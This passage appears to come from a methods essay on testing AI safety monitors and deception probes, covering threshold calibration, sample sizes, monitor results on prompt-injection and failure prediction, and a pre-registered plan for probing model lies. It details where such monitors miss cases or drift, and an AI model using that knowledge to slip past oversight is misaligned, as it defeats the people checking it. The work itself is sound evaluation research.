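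The false-positive rate per step doesn't determine how many runs a person would have to review. An honest BashArena run by the largest Qwen agent has about 78 steps. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the run is 1 − 0.99⁷⁸, or 54%. If the false alarms all fall in the same few runs, as few as 1% of runs could be flagged. The researcher should therefore set the threshold using the highest score in each run.

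Gao also explains how many honest tasks this takes. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m honest tasks. If the true false-alarm rate at that threshold were above α, then all m tasks would have avoided a region that each had more than an α chance of hitting. The probability of that is less than (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping it to 5% requires

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

| Largest acceptable false-alarm rate per task | Fewest honest tasks needed |
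|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The tasks must resemble those the monitor will be used on, and they must be independent, so ten attempts at one task don't count as ten tasks. These counts are also minimums, because a threshold set at the highest honest score may catch few positives. With more honest tasks, the researcher can lower the threshold and keep the same guarantee.

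Gao applied this procedure to four kinds of monitor in October 2026. The monitors in the first two rows of the table combine activations with information from the text, while those in the last two use only activations.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Recall, 5% false-alarm budget | Recall, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Whether the model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
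| Whether an agent will obey a malicious instruction in a tool's output | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 0.874 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

In the third row, the monitor caught none of 38 positive cases at the 5% budget despite its AUROC of 0.922. Part of this gap arises because AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold applies to the highest score in a set of up to ten attempts at the same task. For the browser agent, Gao had only 23 independent honest examples for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10% budget, so the procedure set no threshold. A less careful study could have used a very high threshold, raised no alarms and reported a false-positive rate of zero.

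A valid threshold can still fail on new data. For two other monitors of the tool-using agent, Gao set thresholds to allow at most 10% false alarms, but the rates on the test tasks were 18.7% and 20.0%. If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution, the first monitor would have had only about a 0.2% chance of a rate that high. The tasks must have differed in some way that affected honest scores.

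This problem shows up only if the threshold comes from data outside the test set. *Telling FIBS* set its agent thresholds on the honest steps of the test scenarios, which guarantees a false-positive rate of about 1% on those steps. That is a fair way to compare detectors, but it can't show what the false-positive rate would be in deployment.

### A sample plan and its flaws

Here is a plausible plan for testing an instruction-pair deception probe:

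1. Train the probe on 200 factual statements and hold out a random 20%.
2. Choose the layer with the highest AUROC on the held-out statements.
3. Have the model write 100 honest and 100 dishonest replies, using system prompts that tell it which to write.
4. Set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of the honest test replies.
5. Conclude that the probe detects deception if AUROC is above 0.9.

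The most serious flaw is in step 3. The system prompt determines the label in both training and testing, so a probe that detects an instruction to lie could get a perfect score. The replies do come from the model itself, but that changes only one row of the table of differences. Step 2 worsens the problem by choosing the layer on data where style and deception are correlated.

Step 4 uses the test set to choose the threshold, and 1% of 100 replies is only one reply. Supporting a 1% rate would take at least 299 independent honest examples. Step 5 generalizes from one kind of lie to all deception. It also doesn't include a comparison with a simpler method, so the plan could count as a success even if a judge did better.

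A better plan is to start with the claim and work backwards. The numbers below are examples, since the right ones depend on what the monitor is for.

1. **State the claim.** On one version of the model, the probe detects false factual statements in replies of up to 500 words, when the prompt gives a reason to lie but no instruction to lie.
2. **Train the probe.** Use the usual instruction pairs, and add harmless role-play labelled as honest. Also train a version without the additions, to see whether they help.
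3. **Choose the layer on a separate family.** Use pressured lies from one setting, such as sales conversations. Fix the layer, the tokens and the weights before going further.
4. **Build three test families.** These could be customer service, job references and progress reports. Each has 100 plain lies, 100 lies from characters, 100 plain honest replies and 100 honest replies from characters. Ask each question neutrally first to check what the model believes, and where possible take honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt.
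5. **Set the threshold elsewhere.** Collect 1,000 honest replies that resemble real use, one per conversation. By Gao's method, the fifth-highest score supports a false-positive rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence.
6. **Run the comparisons.** Give a judge the text, ask the model whether its reply was true, and train a probe on each test family by cross-validation. Set the judge's threshold and the threshold for the model's own answers on the same 1,000 replies.
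7. **Fix the failure criterion.** The claim fails if, in any family, the probe catches fewer than 60 of the 100 plain lies, flags more than 5 of the 100 honest replies from characters, or catches no more plain lies than the judge or the model's own answers.

The additions in step 2 may not help, so the plan includes the simpler version for comparison. When Cooney and colleagues trained on the more varied instruction pairs from Natarajan and colleagues, median balanced accuracy across their models fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

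The limits in step 7 allow for chance. A probe with a true recall of 70% in every family would meet the minimum of 60 in all three about 96% of the time. A probe with a true flag rate of 10% on honest role-play would stay within the limit of 5 in a given family only about 6% of the time. Researchers should make such calculations before collecting data, to check that a good probe will usually pass and a bad one will usually fail.

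Writing the criterion down in advance matters because a researcher could otherwise make a disappointing result look better in many ways, such as changing the layer, dropping a family or deciding that the missed lies weren't really lies. Before testing began, Gao set a minimum of 40 positive cases for the tool-using agent. There were only 38, so Gao labelled the evidence insufficient and added no further cases.

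If the probe fails but a probe trained on the target data succeeds, better contrast data might solve the problem. The researcher can then use the family on which the original probe failed for development, but needs a new family for the next test.

### When realistic data are scarce

One could object, following Smith and colleagues' argument, that requiring realistic tests would rule out any useful work on deception probes, because nobody has a large, reliably labelled collection of lies that a capable model told for its own reasons.

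The objection is right about recall but much weaker for false positives. Honest replies are plentiful, and a developer needs no confirmed lies to measure how often a probe flags real conversations, assuming only that deception in ordinary traffic is rare. A probe that flags 10% of everyday conversations is unusable as an alarm whatever its recall, so measuring false positives alone can rule out a bad monitor.

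Testing a probe on a few realistic lies can also refute a strong claim about its recall, though it can't establish one. If a probe caught 90% of such lies, it would catch five or fewer out of ten only about 0.2% of the time, so that result would be enough to reject the claim. But catching all ten would only support a recall of at least 74%, with 95% confidence, and only for lies like those ten.

For everything else, the claim should be limited to the changes that the test covered. Showing that "this probe detects deception" would take data that nobody has, but a few thousand replies, most of which the model can generate, are enough to show that "this probe catches at least 60% of pressured lies about facts in three new settings, on this version of the model." The write-up should also list the rows of the table that the test left out, such as long transcripts or lies learned in training.

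A narrow claim may not cover the case people care about most. For example, a test on pressured lies gives limited reassurance to a company worried about a model that hides a goal. Model organisms can provide some of the missing evidence, provided that researchers have checked what those models believe, but only about lies trained in by similar methods. If the company still uses the probe to detect hidden goals, it is assuming that the probe will transfer, and it should say so when it describes the monitor.
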